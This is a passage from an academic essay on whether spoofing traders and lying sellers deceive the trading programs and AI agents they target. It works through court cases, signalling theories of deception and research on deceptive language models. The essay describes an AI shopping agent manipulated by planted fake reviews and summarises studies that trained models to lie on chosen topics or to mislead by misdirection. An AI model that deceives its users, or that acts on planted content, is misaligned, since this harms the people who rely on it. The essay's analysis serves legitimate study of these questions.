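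Defenders can reply, with some support from the Privy Council's *Credit Suisse Life (Bermuda) Ltd v Bidzina Ivanishvili and 6 others* (2025), that the firm trusted the order book in general and that deceit requires no conscious thought about a particular message. According to Mondaq's *Privy Council holds that there is no legal requirement in the tort*, the court held that a claimant need not have been aware of a false representation. An unconscious assumption is enough if the defendant's words or conduct caused it and the claimant did not make it independently. Mishcon de Reya's *Ignorance is bliss* notes that the claimant must still prove the representation induced him to make the contract, and that English courts need not follow the decision, though they probably will.

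The condition that the deceiver must cause the assumption is a problem for the claim that the market maker was deceived. A waiter probably never thinks about whether a diner will pay, but he assumes it because the diner sat down and ordered. If the diner never meant to pay, he deceived the waiter. The market maker's staff did not know that the trader existed, and whatever they assumed about orders in general, they assumed before he placed his.

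A more promising view is that the firm had delegated a judgment to its program. Its staff decided that heavy buying usually signals demand and wrote the pricing rule accordingly. Suppose a shop owner tells a new assistant to give a discount to anyone with a student card, and a customer shows the assistant a forged one. The assistant may not know what the card means, but it is natural to say that the customer deceived the owner, who decided what the card should count for. The trader similarly exploited a decision that the firm had already made. A court could ask the programmer why the firm adopted the rule, much as the judges in *Quoine* examined Boonen's reasons for his fallback price.

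This reply is less convincing for a learned model, because perhaps nobody at the firm decided that heavy buying signals demand. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that such software undermines legal tests of intent and reliance generally. An expert can probe what he calls a weak black box and roughly rank its inputs by importance, but cannot do even that with a strong one. The design may reveal an overall aim, such as maximising profit, but not how the program will pursue it.

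Bathaee imagines a large investor that uses an opaque AI to choose which companies to invest in. One of those companies lied about a sham research project. The investor can show that it gave the AI figures that depended on the project, such as research spending, but those figures may not have affected the AI's decision. With a strong black box, reliance would be nearly impossible to prove. With a weak one, the investor would probably need a copy of the AI as it stood when it made the investment, so that an expert could change the inputs and see whether the decision changed. Bathaee adds that requiring the company to disprove reliance would only give the company the same impossible task.

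Even a perfect experiment on such a copy would prove only that the false figures caused the purchase. To show that the company deceived the investor through a delegated judgment, one must also identify a person who decided that the figures deserved trust. A defender of this view could say that the investor's staff decided this when they chose to feed company accounts to the AI. The staff did make a real decision, and a company that publishes false accounts takes advantage of it. But that decision is much less specific than a rule about buy and sell orders, and even less specific if the staff feed the AI everything they can find.

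Bathaee uses agency law to assign responsibility for harm that opaque software causes. He cites William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist, who held a tavern keeper responsible if his servant sold a customer bad wine, because the keeper had given "impliedly a general command" to sell it. Bathaee would similarly make people who let an opaque AI act unsupervised bear the resulting risks. His reason is that they chose to deploy software nobody could predict, which suggests that they should also bear the risk of others misleading it. That counts against reversing his argument to claim that if the AI's acts are its user's acts, a lie to the AI is a lie to its user. A defender of that claim would answer that courts rarely excuse a deliberate liar because his victim was careless.

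### When the agent chooses its own sources

When an AI agent searches for information, its principal may not choose the inputs. Suppose a woman tells her agent to buy a quiet refrigerator for under $800. The agent finds a forum she has never heard of, where the manufacturer of a noisy model has planted false reviews, and it buys that model.

The purchase is probably still hers. UNCITRAL's drafters expected people to use systems that others run and over which they have little control themselves, and under article 6 an automated action does not lose its legal effect merely because it draws on a source that keeps changing. Whose beliefs matter is much less clear. The programmer's state of mind is little help, because the agent's developer didn't know about the refrigerator either. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop for computers that "could therefore be said to have a mind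 of [their] own", and the appeal judges confined their test to deterministic programs.

If the agent tells the woman that owners find the refrigerator quiet and she approves the purchase, she believes the lie and acts on it. The agent has then passed on the lie, as the father did in *Langridge v Levy*, and the rule about lies passed on by someone else fits well, as long as the manufacturer had reason to expect that its reviews would reach buyers this way.

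If the agent buys without asking her, she may believe only that it will find something suitable. A defender could reply that a human shopper working for her would also have chosen whom to consult, and that a lie to him would have counted as a lie to her. But it would have counted because he believed it. The comparison therefore requires the agent to have beliefs too, in which case it is more than a channel. Unless the defender accepts that, the false belief has to be the woman's own. The manufacturer's lie will cause her to believe that she has bought a quiet refrigerator, but only when the agent reports the purchase, after she has paid.

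## The view that the market as a whole is deceived

The false reviews could mislead more people than the woman who wanted a quiet refrigerator, because other shoppers and their agents read the same forum. Some people think that planting false reviews or placing false orders is wrong because it corrupts a signal many others depend on. On this view, there is no need to find one victim who formed a false belief at the right moment. Counterfeiting is wrong for a similar reason. A forged banknote may pass through a dozen hands at full value without costing any holder a penny, but forgery still makes everyone's money less trustworthy.

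In a stock market, the shared signal is the price and the order book behind it. While the false order for 20,000 shares was in the book, anyone who bought from the market maker's program paid $10.05 a share instead of $10.02. A saver who bought 100 shares then paid $3 too much, although she may never have looked at the order book and the trader did not know she existed.

### From false statements to false orders

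The Supreme Court accepted in *Basic* that an investor can rely on a false statement she never saw if she trusts a price that reflects it. The same reasoning seems to extend easily to a false order, which may affect the price even more directly because trading programs calculate their prices from the order book. Mark notes in *Spoofing and Layering* that many traders base their strategies on the supply and demand they see at each price, and that their responses to a large order are often automated and almost simultaneous.

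The comparison is weaker in another respect, because Basic's denials were untrue, whereas the false order was a real offer while it stood. Anyone who calls the order a falsehood has to find a claim in it beyond the offer itself, and whether it contained one became the main issue in the criminal cases.

It is also unclear what deceiving "the market" means, since a market has no more of a mind than a program does. Judges usually mean that the manipulator deceives investors. Kirsch (2025), in *United States v. Michael Nowak*, quotes an earlier decision that describes manipulation as making investors believe that "the natural interplay of supply and demand" sets the prices they pay. On this reading, a false belief is easier to find in the saver, who wrongly believed that $10.05 was an honest price, than in the market maker's staff, who correctly believed that most orders were genuine.

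But perhaps only programs were trading at that moment. A defender of the market view would then have to rely on what the programs' owners assumed in general, or say that rigging a price is wrong whatever anyone believes. American law contains elements of both, and European law comes closer to the second.

### A ban that ignores the receiver

The American ban on spoofing applies to futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date, and to some similar products. Before 2010, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, had to prove in a manipulation case that the trader could influence prices, that he specifically intended to, that an artificial price existed, and that he caused it. According to Milbank's *Spoofing under US and UK Law* (2021), the agency won only one contested spoofing case on those terms. Congress then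 created a simpler offence in the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010. 7 U.S.C. 6c(a)(5)(C) defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". A knowing violation carries up to ten years in prison.

The definition does not mention a receiver. If the trader in the share example had been dealing in futures, he would have committed the offence by entering the large order, before any program responded to it. In 2018 Mizuho Bank agreed to pay $250,000 because one of its traders had placed false orders to see how the market would react. Mark points out that the CFTC did not allege that the trader had placed any genuine order that benefited. It is hard to name a victim in that case, but the penalty makes sense if the ban is meant to protect an order book that everyone reads. The CFTC's examples of spoofing also include overloading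 an exchange's quotation system, which disrupts the market without necessarily misleading anybody.

Whether an order is deceptive depends on the trader's intention when he places it. Cancelling orders is normal, and one defendant claimed that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, cancel 98% of theirs. Traders may change their minds, or use a "fill-or-kill" order, which lapses unless somebody fills it immediately and in full. Unlike a spoofer, who hopes his large order won't trade, someone who places a fill-or-kill order hopes it will.

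Prosecutors usually have to infer this intention from trading patterns, and they do not always succeed. Milbank counts five people who had gone to trial over spoofing in futures by mid-2021, of whom three were convicted and two cleared. The Indiana Lawyer's *7th Circuit affirms conviction for spoofing spree* reports finance professor Craig Pirrong's warning that traders may pull back if they fear prosecution for normal activity.

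No American statute bans spoofing in shares by name, so the SEC pursues it under general rules against fraud and manipulation, including section 10(b).

### Why prosecutors also charged fraud

Prosecutors have often charged spoofers with fraud, either in addition to spoofing or instead of it, partly because fraud charges can cover older conduct. The spoofing ban took effect in July 2011, and prosecutors must bring charges under it within five years. The wire fraud statute, which covers fraud by electronic communication, dates from 1952 and allows ten years if the fraud affects a financial institution. Because fraud requires deception, prosecutors argued that anyone who places an order implies that he wants to trade.

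The first major test was the case against Michael Coscia, a futures trader who commissioned two programs to place his orders. Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, describes one round of trading in copper. Coscia offered to sell five contracts at 32755, in the exchange's notation, which was just above the market. He then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750, and somebody bought his five contracts. Next he did the reverse, bidding for five contracts at 32750 and placing large sell orders, totalling 184 contracts, at 32770 and then 32765. Somebody sold him the five contracts, and he cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second and earned him the smallest possible price difference on each contract. He repeated it tens of thousands of times over ten weeks in 2011 and made $1.4 million.

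The man who designed the programs testified that Coscia had wanted them to act "like a decoy", which he took to mean getting a reaction from other algorithms. The programs cancelled the large orders after a few milliseconds, when somebody filled part of one, or when the small order was complete. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), other traders filled about 36% of his small orders and 0.08% of his large ones. Witnesses from rival firms said that the large orders had tricked their algorithms into filling the small ones. One firm lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, another put its losses in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and some traders left the market.

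Coscia argued that his orders were real because other traders could accept them, and did so thousands of times. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, replied that he had confused "illusory orders with an illusion of market movement". Each order was a real offer, but together they gave a false impression of rising or falling demand. He had designed his programs to create that impression while avoiding the trades. The court upheld his convictions for spoofing and commodities fraud and his three-year sentence.

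This answer suits the market view because it places the falsehood in the market's movement, so no single order has to be false. The judges were less careful about who was misled. The jury had to decide whether the scheme could influence "the person to whom it is addressed", and the appeal judges cited the tricked algorithms as evidence that it could. They did not discuss whether tricking an algorithm is the same as deceiving its owner.

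### What an order implies

That question came up more directly in the case of James Vorley and Cedric Chanu, who traded precious metals futures by hand at Deutsche Bank. The *Appendix* (2022) to Vorley's petition to the Supreme Court contains the opinions of the trial judge, John Tharp, and the appeal judge, Joel Flaum. In February 2010 Vorley was buying 15 gold contracts and still needed four when the price rose above his bid. He placed eleven sell orders of ten contracts each, which made up almost 59% of the visible order book. The midpoint between the best buying and selling prices fell from about $1,088.45 to $1,088.30, and he got his four contracts almost immediately. Prosecutors showed the jury 61 such episodes. Across them, the two men's genuine orders filled about ten times faster when large orders stood on the other side.

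They knew many of their victims used software. Chanu congratulated another trader on having "tricked" all the algorithms and asked to learn how. The next day, when a colleague asked whether he was flashing bids to help him sell, Chanu said he was, "just to trigger" the algorithm.

Wire fraud requires a false representation, unlike the commodities fraud of which Coscia was convicted. Vorley and Chanu argued that they had never made one. Flaum agreed that placing an order is not a promise never to cancel it. But he held that an order signals an intention to trade, so placing one with a secret intention to cancel is a half-truth, and that an implied falsehood is enough for wire fraud.

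The evidence for the implied claim came largely from the exchange. A CME official testified that its rules had always forbidden placing orders without intending to trade, and other witnesses said that market participants took orders at face value. An order therefore gets its meaning partly from the rules of the venue where it is placed, much as a raised hand counts as a bid in an auction room. On a platform where nobody expected orders to be sincere, the same order might imply nothing about the trader's intentions.

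The defence also had a good argument about programs. Employees of two trading firms, Citadel and Quantlab, had testified that their software used the order book to see what was being traded, the price and size of each order, and whether it was to buy or sell. The defence said that since the software took no account of the sender's intention, the intention could not have been material.

Tharp answered that the firms treated entries in the order book as evidence of supply and demand because they understood that traders meant them. The Quantlab witness had said that his firm would not want to trade on the exchange if orders routinely misrepresented what traders wanted. This is persuasive, but it concerns the firm's decision to let its program use the order book, which came long before any particular false order. The spoofers therefore abused trust in the order book as a whole, as the market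 view holds. Tharp added that prosecutors did not have to prove that either firm's program had relied on a given order, since materiality does not require reliance.

The jury convicted Vorley on three counts and Chanu on seven, and acquitted them of conspiracy and the other charges. Each was sentenced to a year and a day. In Vorley's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Burlingame, Mazur and colleagues (2022) argued that appeals courts disagreed about whether an implied falsehood is enough for wire fraud. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2023 (SCOTUSblog, *Vorley v. United States*). After the trial judge's initial ruling, the law firm Paul Hastings had complained in *Vorley wire fraud ruling inconsistent with precedent and the commodity exchange act* that the judge's reading of wire fraud arguably made the CFTC's manipulation rules superfluous.

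The Seventh Circuit has kept to its position, upholding the fraud convictions of two more metals traders in 2023, in a case summarised in Justia's *United States v. Bases* (2023), and of three others in 2025. The three argued that the people they traded with had received exactly the contracts they paid for. Kirsch rejected this mainly because the Supreme Court had just held, in *Kousisis v. United States*, that tricking someone into a contract can be fraud even without economic loss. He added that the deception in spoofing "is filtered through third parties and the market as a whole", which makes it resemble fraud on the market. This is a clear judicial statement of the market view, but it was only a supporting reason, and other appeals courts are free to disagree. Prosecutions continue, and Appel (2026) reports a recent one in *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison for extensive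 market spoofing scheme*.

### The European test

European Union law depends less on the trader's intention. Under article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation, placing an order is market manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or if it secures, or is likely to secure, the price at an abnormal or artificial level. The trader has a defence if he shows that he had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that regulators accept. The article expressly covers orders and cancellations by algorithm, including those that make it harder for others to identify genuine orders. The basic prohibition does not require intention, but a separate directive requires member states to punish serious manipulation as a crime when it is intentional.

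The difference could matter if the sender is a machine too. Suppose a firm trains a program to make money, and the program starts placing and cancelling large orders because this was profitable in training. An American prosecutor would have to find a person who intended the cancellations, while a European regulator could ask whether the orders were likely to mislead. People could still dispute what counts as misleading, and Norway's Supreme Court acquitted two day traders who had made money by exploiting a predictable trading robot.

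The Court of Justice of the European Union has also ruled that a price can be at an abnormal or artificial level without staying there for any minimum time. The 2011 ruling, in case C-445/09, concerned a dispute between the trading firm IMC Securities and the Dutch markets regulator under the directive that preceded the regulation. The Court relied on the directive's aim of protecting the integrity of markets and investors' confidence in them. A minimum time could exclude schemes like Coscia's, which programs can complete in less than a second.

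### What private investors have to plead

An American investor who sues over manipulated shares under section 10(b) must prove reliance, but she need not have seen the false order. In *ATSI Communications v. Shaar Fund* (2007), the federal appeals court in New York said that she must have suffered damage through reliance on "an assumption of an efficient market free of manipulation". A fund that trades by program can plead this as easily as a person, because the fund itself holds the assumption. ATSI had accused investors of driving down its share price by short selling (selling borrowed shares), and it lost. The court held that even heavy short selling is not manipulation unless something more creates a false impression of how other traders value the shares.

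Spoofing can create the false impression, but investors who sue over it have had mixed results. In 2016 a federal judge in Chicago rejected a claim by CP Stone Fort Holdings against unidentified traders, reasoning that anyone could have accepted the orders before they were cancelled. Judge Ripple distinguished that decision a year later because no one in that case had built a program to avoid trading. In 2022 a New York judge allowed Harrington Global Opportunity Fund to pursue a spoofing claim against several brokers over its sales of shares in a drug company.

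Loss is often harder to plead than reliance. Northwest Biotherapeutics, a small biotech company, accused several market makers of repeatedly spoofing its shares while it was selling stock to raise money. A New York court found that the company had described the spoofing adequately, but dismissed the complaint in February 2024, with permission to amend it, because the company had not adequately connected the spoofing to its losses. If a false order lowers the price for a few seconds, an investor who sells an hour later has to explain why the price was still too low. European regulators have not had to show such a lasting effect since the IMC ruling.

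### Hidden orders

If it is wrong to distort a signal that many people depend on, much ordinary trading looks suspect. A fund that wants 20,000 shares seldom announces it. To make other traders underestimate demand, it may split the purchase into many small orders or place an "iceberg" order, which shows only a small part at a time. The market maker's program in the share example raises its prices by three cents in response to an order for 20,000 shares. If a fund shows only 1,000 at a time, the program may sell all 20,000 at $10.02 instead of $10.05, and its owner will receive $600 less. The false order cost the firm only $30. Yet the CME allows iceberg orders, while spoofers can go to prison.

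Coscia, Vorley and Chanu all made this comparison. Ripple replied that traders design iceberg orders to trade, whereas Coscia designed his large orders to avoid trading. This explains why the anti-spoofing provision does not cover icebergs, but it would make little difference to a market maker that has misjudged demand. Tharp gave a better answer, which was that an iceberg order understates the trader's interest but does not advertise interest that doesn't exist, and that its purpose is to keep the price from moving. The distinction resembles the one in *Basic* between answering "no comment" and issuing a false denial. Traders know that the visible order book is incomplete, so the hidden part of an order does not contradict anything they have been led to believe.

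Still, traders also know that some visible orders are false, so their knowledge cannot fully explain the difference. The exchange permits hidden size and forbids insincere orders, and a defender of the market view needs a reason to draw the line there. One reason is that hiding size protects large investors. Ripple mentions critics who say that fast trading firms detect what ordinary investors intend and move prices against them. Without that protection, some large investors might trade less, and prices would then reflect less of what they know. Spoofing has no comparable benefit. This version of the market view is more defensible, but under it the wrong lies in breaking the rules that keep prices useful rather than in distorting a price, and people can reasonably disagree about what those rules should be.

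A trader can also mislead the market with orders he intends to trade. Suppose the fund sells 500 shares openly, to suggest that a large holder is getting out, and then quietly buys 20,000 at the lower price. It has not broken the American ban on spoofing, and none of its orders falsely implied a wish to trade. But it has misled other traders about what it wants at least as badly as a spoofer would. The market view can explain why this is wrong, and article 12 may well prohibit it.

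The market view is much less helpful when the lie is private. If a seller gives false answers to one buyer's AI agent, all public prices and order books remain as accurate as before. If anyone is deceived, it must be the buyer, unless the agent itself can be deceived.

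## The view that the machine itself is deceived

When a seller lies to a buyer's AI agent in private, the most direct description is that he deceived the agent. People who accept this description define deception by what a message does to its receiver, so they need not think the agent is conscious. On some of their definitions, the receiver can be an insect or a computer program.

### Deceiving a firefly

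Biologists often describe animals as deceptive even when the animals are too simple to have intentions. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, point out that the traditional definition of deception excludes such cases because it requires intentionally causing a false belief. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a broader definition in his book *Signals* (2010).

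Skyrms uses a simple game in which a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an act. Both players' payoffs depend on the act and the state. A signal carries information if it changes the probabilities of the states from the receiver's standpoint. It is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises that of a false one. Skyrms calls it deception when a sender systematically sends misleading signals and this "benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver".

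A receiver can be deceived without believing anything outright. A large poker bet, for example, can make an opponent fold just by raising his doubts. The receiver doesn't need a mind either, since Skyrms wants his theory to cover bacteria, and the probabilities can simply reflect how often a signal accompanies each state. Fallis and Lewis add in a note that we might also want to talk about deceiving simple machines.

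### A program that learns from large bids

Spoofing fits this definition well. Suppose a trading program has to decide when to buy a share. Half the time, there is real demand for the share and its price will rise. A large bid (a large order to buy) appears 80% of the time when demand is real and 20% of the time when it isn't, perhaps because some traders change their minds. The program learns these frequencies from past data. Out of 100 occasions, 40 have a large bid with real demand and 10 have a large bid without it, so when the program sees a large bid, it infers that the probability of real demand is 0.8.

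A purchase gains 1 if demand is real and loses 2 if it isn't, so buying pays only when the probability of real demand is above two-thirds. The program therefore buys when it sees a large bid and not otherwise. After spoofers arrive, a large bid appears on 60% of the occasions when there is no real demand.

| Out of 100 occasions | Before the spoofers | After they arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Large bids with real demand | 40 | 40 |
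| Large bids without real demand | 10 | 30 |
| True probability of real demand, given a large bid | 40/50 = 0.80 | 40/70 ≈ 0.57 |
| Expected result of each purchase | 0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 2 = +0.40 | 0.57 × 1 − 0.43 × 2 ≈ −0.29 |
| Total result | +20 | −20 |

Until someone retrains the program, it keeps inferring a 0.8 probability of real demand from false bids and buying at a loss. There is no real demand, so each false bid lowers the probability the program gives to the truth from 0.5 to 0.2. If the spoofers sell to the program at a raised price, they gain at its expense and so meet every part of Skyrms's definition.

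Retraining stops the losses but doesn't restore the old profit. The program's estimate after a large bid is now 0.57, which is too low to justify buying. It can't distinguish honest bids from false ones, so it ignores both, and its total result is zero instead of +20.

More cautious spoofers could continue longer. If they raised the 20% figure only to 30%, the true probability would be 0.73 and each purchase would still earn about 0.18 on average. Even a retrained program would keep buying after large bids, so false bids would still work.

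### Repairs to the definition

Fallis and Lewis agree with Skyrms that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits its sender, but they think his definition counts too many signals as deceptive. Their first objection is to his test for misleading signals. A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and you turn over one cup and find it empty. The probability for each remaining cup rises from one-third to one-half. Skyrms's test says you were misled, because the probability of a wrong cup went up, although you have plainly learned something. Fallis and Lewis would call a signal misleading only if it makes the probabilities as a whole less accurate. Philosophers disagree about how to measure accuracy, but this doesn't matter in the large-bid example, because it has only two states and every measure gives a worse score when the probability of the true one falls.

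Fallis and Lewis also object to how Skyrms measures the sender's benefit, which is to compare what she got with what she would have got if the receiver had known the truth. Suppose a false order earns a trader $10 more than he would have made if everyone had known his plans, but he would have made $50 more by placing no order. He benefited from misleading people by Skyrms's test, yet he seems to have made a mistake and has no reason to do it again. Fallis and Lewis require a benefit that makes the misleading signal no accident, for instance because evolution or learning reinforces it. They drop the requirement that the receiver be worse off, since people tell white lies for the listener's own good.

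The revised benefit requirement is useful when a program has learned to spoof although nobody at the firm intended it to. The program keeps placing false orders because they are profitable, so those orders count as deceptive. The 10 large bids from traders who changed their minds do not count as deceptive, even though each misled the buying program just as much.

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, define deception in terms of function instead of benefit. The function of something is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. On this account, something deceives when its function is to misinform and it succeeds. Natural selection gave the firefly's flash that function, and a liar's intention gives it to his lie. Nobody has to gain or lose from the deception, so the account covers a lie that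 hurts the liar and helps the listener. It might also cover the Mizuho trader who placed false orders just to see how the market would react. The book *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025) abandons the idea that deception is a kind of manipulation, partly because of Artiga and Paternotte's arguments.

### After the receiver has adapted

The first repair implies, awkwardly, that a mimic's flash eventually stops deceiving male fireflies. Once the males have evolved to allow for mimics, a flash indicates that a female of one genus or the other is nearby, but doesn't change the odds between them. Like the empty cup, it only rules something out, namely that neither is nearby. Fallis and Lewis at first accepted this consequence, though they admitted that the flash still seems to deceive the male.

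The same difficulty arises with the retrained program. If the only two states are real demand and no real demand, a false bid still misleads the program slightly, because it lowers the probability the program gives to the truth from 0.5 to 0.43. But an analyst could just as well distinguish three states: a large bid with real demand, a large bid without it, and no large bid. The program gives these probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 before it looks at the order book. A false bid rules out the last state and raises the probability of the true one from 0.3 to 0.43, so it makes the program's estimates more accurate. It seems wrong that whether a spoofer deceived anyone depends on how an analyst divides up the possibilities.

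One way out is to fix what a signal means, so that it can be false even when the receiver has allowed for falsehoods. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* shows why this is hard if usage is the only guide. Someone could insist that when a speaker says "dog" the word means tree, and that he is "lying four times out of five". Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems* (2014), takes a signal's meaning from the nearest stable arrangement in which each state has its own signal. In that arrangement a large bid would mean real demand, so a spoofer's bid is false however well the program has adapted. A later paper by Fallis and Lewis, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, also offers a new account of meaning, on which the mimic does deceive. The court that convicted Vorley and Chanu had an easier task, because the exchange's rules helped settle what an order implied.

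In *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte (2023) now say that deception must produce or maintain a false representation in the receiver, meaning an internal state that is about the world and is inaccurate. Keeping the receiver from learning the truth isn't enough. They admit that camouflage is a difficult case. On their account, it deceives a predator that already represents the area as free of prey, but not one that has no view on the matter.

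An iceberg order is a sort of camouflage. A market maker's program usually estimates demand, and a fund that shows only 1,000 of its order's 20,000 shares keeps that estimate too low. By Artiga and Paternotte's reasoning, the fund probably deceives the program, even though the exchange allows the order. A defender of their account can accept this conclusion only by also accepting that some deception is permissible.

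### Acting as though one had seen it

Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors start from the receiver's actions in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate their definition. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it was false. A sender deceives the agent about a proposition when three conditions hold:

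1. The sender intentionally causes the agent's decision.
2. The agent believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. The sender does not believe the proposition.

Intention is also defined by behaviour. Roughly, a sender intends an outcome if it chose its strategy to get that outcome, and another strategy would have served it just as well if the outcome had been guaranteed.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small war game. A player is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only he knows which. He can defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees his choice then decides whether to attack. He gets 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending if he is strong or retreating if he is weak. The opponent wants to attack only a weak player, so its best strategy is to attack anyone who retreats.

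A weak player therefore does better by defending. The opponent holds back, as it would if it had seen that he was strong, but it would have attacked if it had seen that he was weak. So it falsely believes that he is strong. He defended to prevent an attack, since he would have retreated if he had been sure that it wouldn't attack. All three conditions hold, and neither player has to be human. Sahbane and colleagues wrote an algorithm that checks the conditions in every possible situation in two small games, and used it to reject deceptive strategies during training.

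Under the definition, the spoofers' large false bids clearly deceive the program before retraining, because it buys just as it would if it had observed real demand. After retraining, the bids still shift its estimate a little but no longer deceive it, because it doesn't buy.

But the retrained program also reveals a weakness in the definition. After a large bid, it gives real demand a probability of 0.57, yet it stays out of the market, exactly as it would if it had observed that there was none. If it had observed real demand, it would have bought. By the two tests, it therefore believes that there is no real demand, even though it considers that less likely. The tests detect something closer to acceptance, which here means treating something as true when deciding what to do. Acceptance may be enough for a lawyer to show that a falsehood changed a decision, but it isn't quite what people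 ordinarily mean by belief.

### Whether language models have beliefs

Researchers have applied these ideas to language models, though mostly to find out whether a model deceives. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes a 2023 study in which Ward and co-authors trained models to answer truthfully except on a chosen topic, such as fruit. Larger models generally gave more consistent answers when the researchers rephrased the questions, but they were also better at confining their falsehoods to the chosen topic. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) adopts Ward's definition partly because it doesn't require a lie. It reports that a deceptive computer-game character relied on misdirection 95.8% of the time, mostly using true statements and careful framing. The definition also suits spoofing, because a spoofer's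 false bid is a real offer and so doesn't involve a lie.

*An Assessment of Model-On-Model Deception* (2024) treats language models as the victims. It found that other models could deceive them at every level of ability tested, and that more capable models were only slightly better at resisting. But those models are now old, and leading a model to a wrong answer doesn't show that it had a belief.

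The best evidence on that point comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 responses, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then tried to explain all 16 with a single number, the model's degree of belief, which they inferred from some of the responses and used to predict the rest.

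For highly capable models, the predictions put the responses in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method did much worse with weaker models, whose decisions also changed when Smolin and Wilder reworded the same choice as a bet. Asking the best models for a probability gave over 90% of the full method's predictive power. Treating belief as a matter of degree also avoids the difficulty with the retrained program, because a program could then believe that demand is probably real but too uncertain to justify buying.

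Smolin and Wilder tested only one-off decisions about yes-or-no facts, and they concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. They also found that a model can reach different beliefs about the same case, since about half the variation in its stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning it happened to follow. A seller who lies to an agent therefore deceives one run of that agent, and another run might have doubted him.

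*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that it can be much harder to attribute beliefs to language models than to people or animals. Changing the context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An agent that acts as though a seller's claim were true may therefore be playing a role rather than believing the claim, though this seems less plausible if it has spent its principal's money because of the claim.

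### Ice, pixels and planted reviews

Definitions of this kind seem to let someone deceive a thermostat with an ice pack. A cold reading normally indicates a cold room, so the ice pack produces a signal that raises the probability of a cold room when the room is warm, and the person who put it there gets the heating he wanted. Skyrms could reply that a thermostat has nothing to lose, so nobody benefits at its expense. Fallis and Lewis can't give that reply, because they dropped the requirement that the receiver be made worse off.

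Artiga and Paternotte require the receiver to represent the world, but this may not exclude the thermostat either. Under one theory they consider acceptable, something represents a fact, roughly, if it has an internal mechanism whose function is to enter a certain state when that fact holds. A thermostat's switch fits, because its designer made it close when the room is cold. Artiga and Paternotte answer a similar problem about bacteria by saying that bacteria may have some minimal cognition, and that if they don't, their behaviour merely resembles deception because it shares typical features such as a benefit to the sender. They could say the same about the thermostat, but then they would need a more demanding theory of representation.

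The causal definition has a better answer because it applies only to agents, which are systems that would change their strategy if their actions had different effects. The thermostat passes both tests for belief, since it heats the room as it would if the room were cold and would have stayed off if it had registered the warmth. But it is not an agent, because it would keep cooling a cold room if an electrician wired it to an air conditioner by mistake. A program trained for profit is an agent, because it would learn to stop buying after large bids once this began to lose money.

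This answer also excludes the market maker's program if it follows the simple three-cent rule. The rule stays the same until a person rewrites it, however much money it loses. On the causal definition, then, a spoofer who exploits that rule doesn't deceive the program. A critic could reply that many trained programs don't change either until someone retrains them. If retraining counts as part of the system, it isn't clear why rewriting the three-cent rule shouldn't count too.

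An image classifier, a program that has learned to label pictures, is a harder case. Suppose someone alters a photograph of a cat so slightly that no person would notice, but the classifier labels it a dog. Artiga and Paternotte treat deception as a kind of mimicry in which the copy need only seem similar to the receiver. The altered photograph could be such a copy, since it shares whatever features the classifier uses to recognise dogs. But the alteration exploits a flaw in the classifier and contains nothing that a person would recognise as evidence of a dog. Artiga and Paternotte suggest that a full theory of deception might have to exclude cases such as parasites that affect the nervous systems of small crustaceans and make them swim near the surface, where predators can catch them. The photograph seems closer to deception than the parasite does, because it reaches the classifier through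 the input that the classifier's builders meant it to judge.

The agent that bought a noisy refrigerator because of planted reviews is much more like a deceived person. It can report that it chose the refrigerator because owners called it quiet, and name the forum where it read this. The report could be mistaken, but someone can check it by removing the reviews and seeing whether the agent still buys the same refrigerator. The agent could also have noticed that all the reviews appeared on the same day and discounted them. Unlike the ice pack, the manufacturer's reviews therefore had to withstand some scrutiny.

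These differences look mostly like differences of degree. An engineer could make the thermostat harder to fool by adding a second sensor across the room, and harder still by adding a rule for ignoring sudden drops in temperature. Learning from mistakes and explaining decisions also come in degrees. The clearest difference in kind is that a seller who answers an agent's question asserts that something is true, while a person holding an ice pack to the thermostat does not.

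### Deceived without being wronged

A *Photinus* male that flies to a mimic is deceived and then eaten, but nobody thinks that the mimic wronged him. Skyrms and his critics deliberately left out the breach of faith that Chisholm and Feehan thought essential to lying, because fireflies don't make promises. Anyone who says that a spoofer wronged a program therefore needs a further argument, for example that the program has interests of its own. Deception in this broad sense may even be welcome. An engineer who tests a trading program with false orders deceives it, if anyone can, for its owner's benefit.

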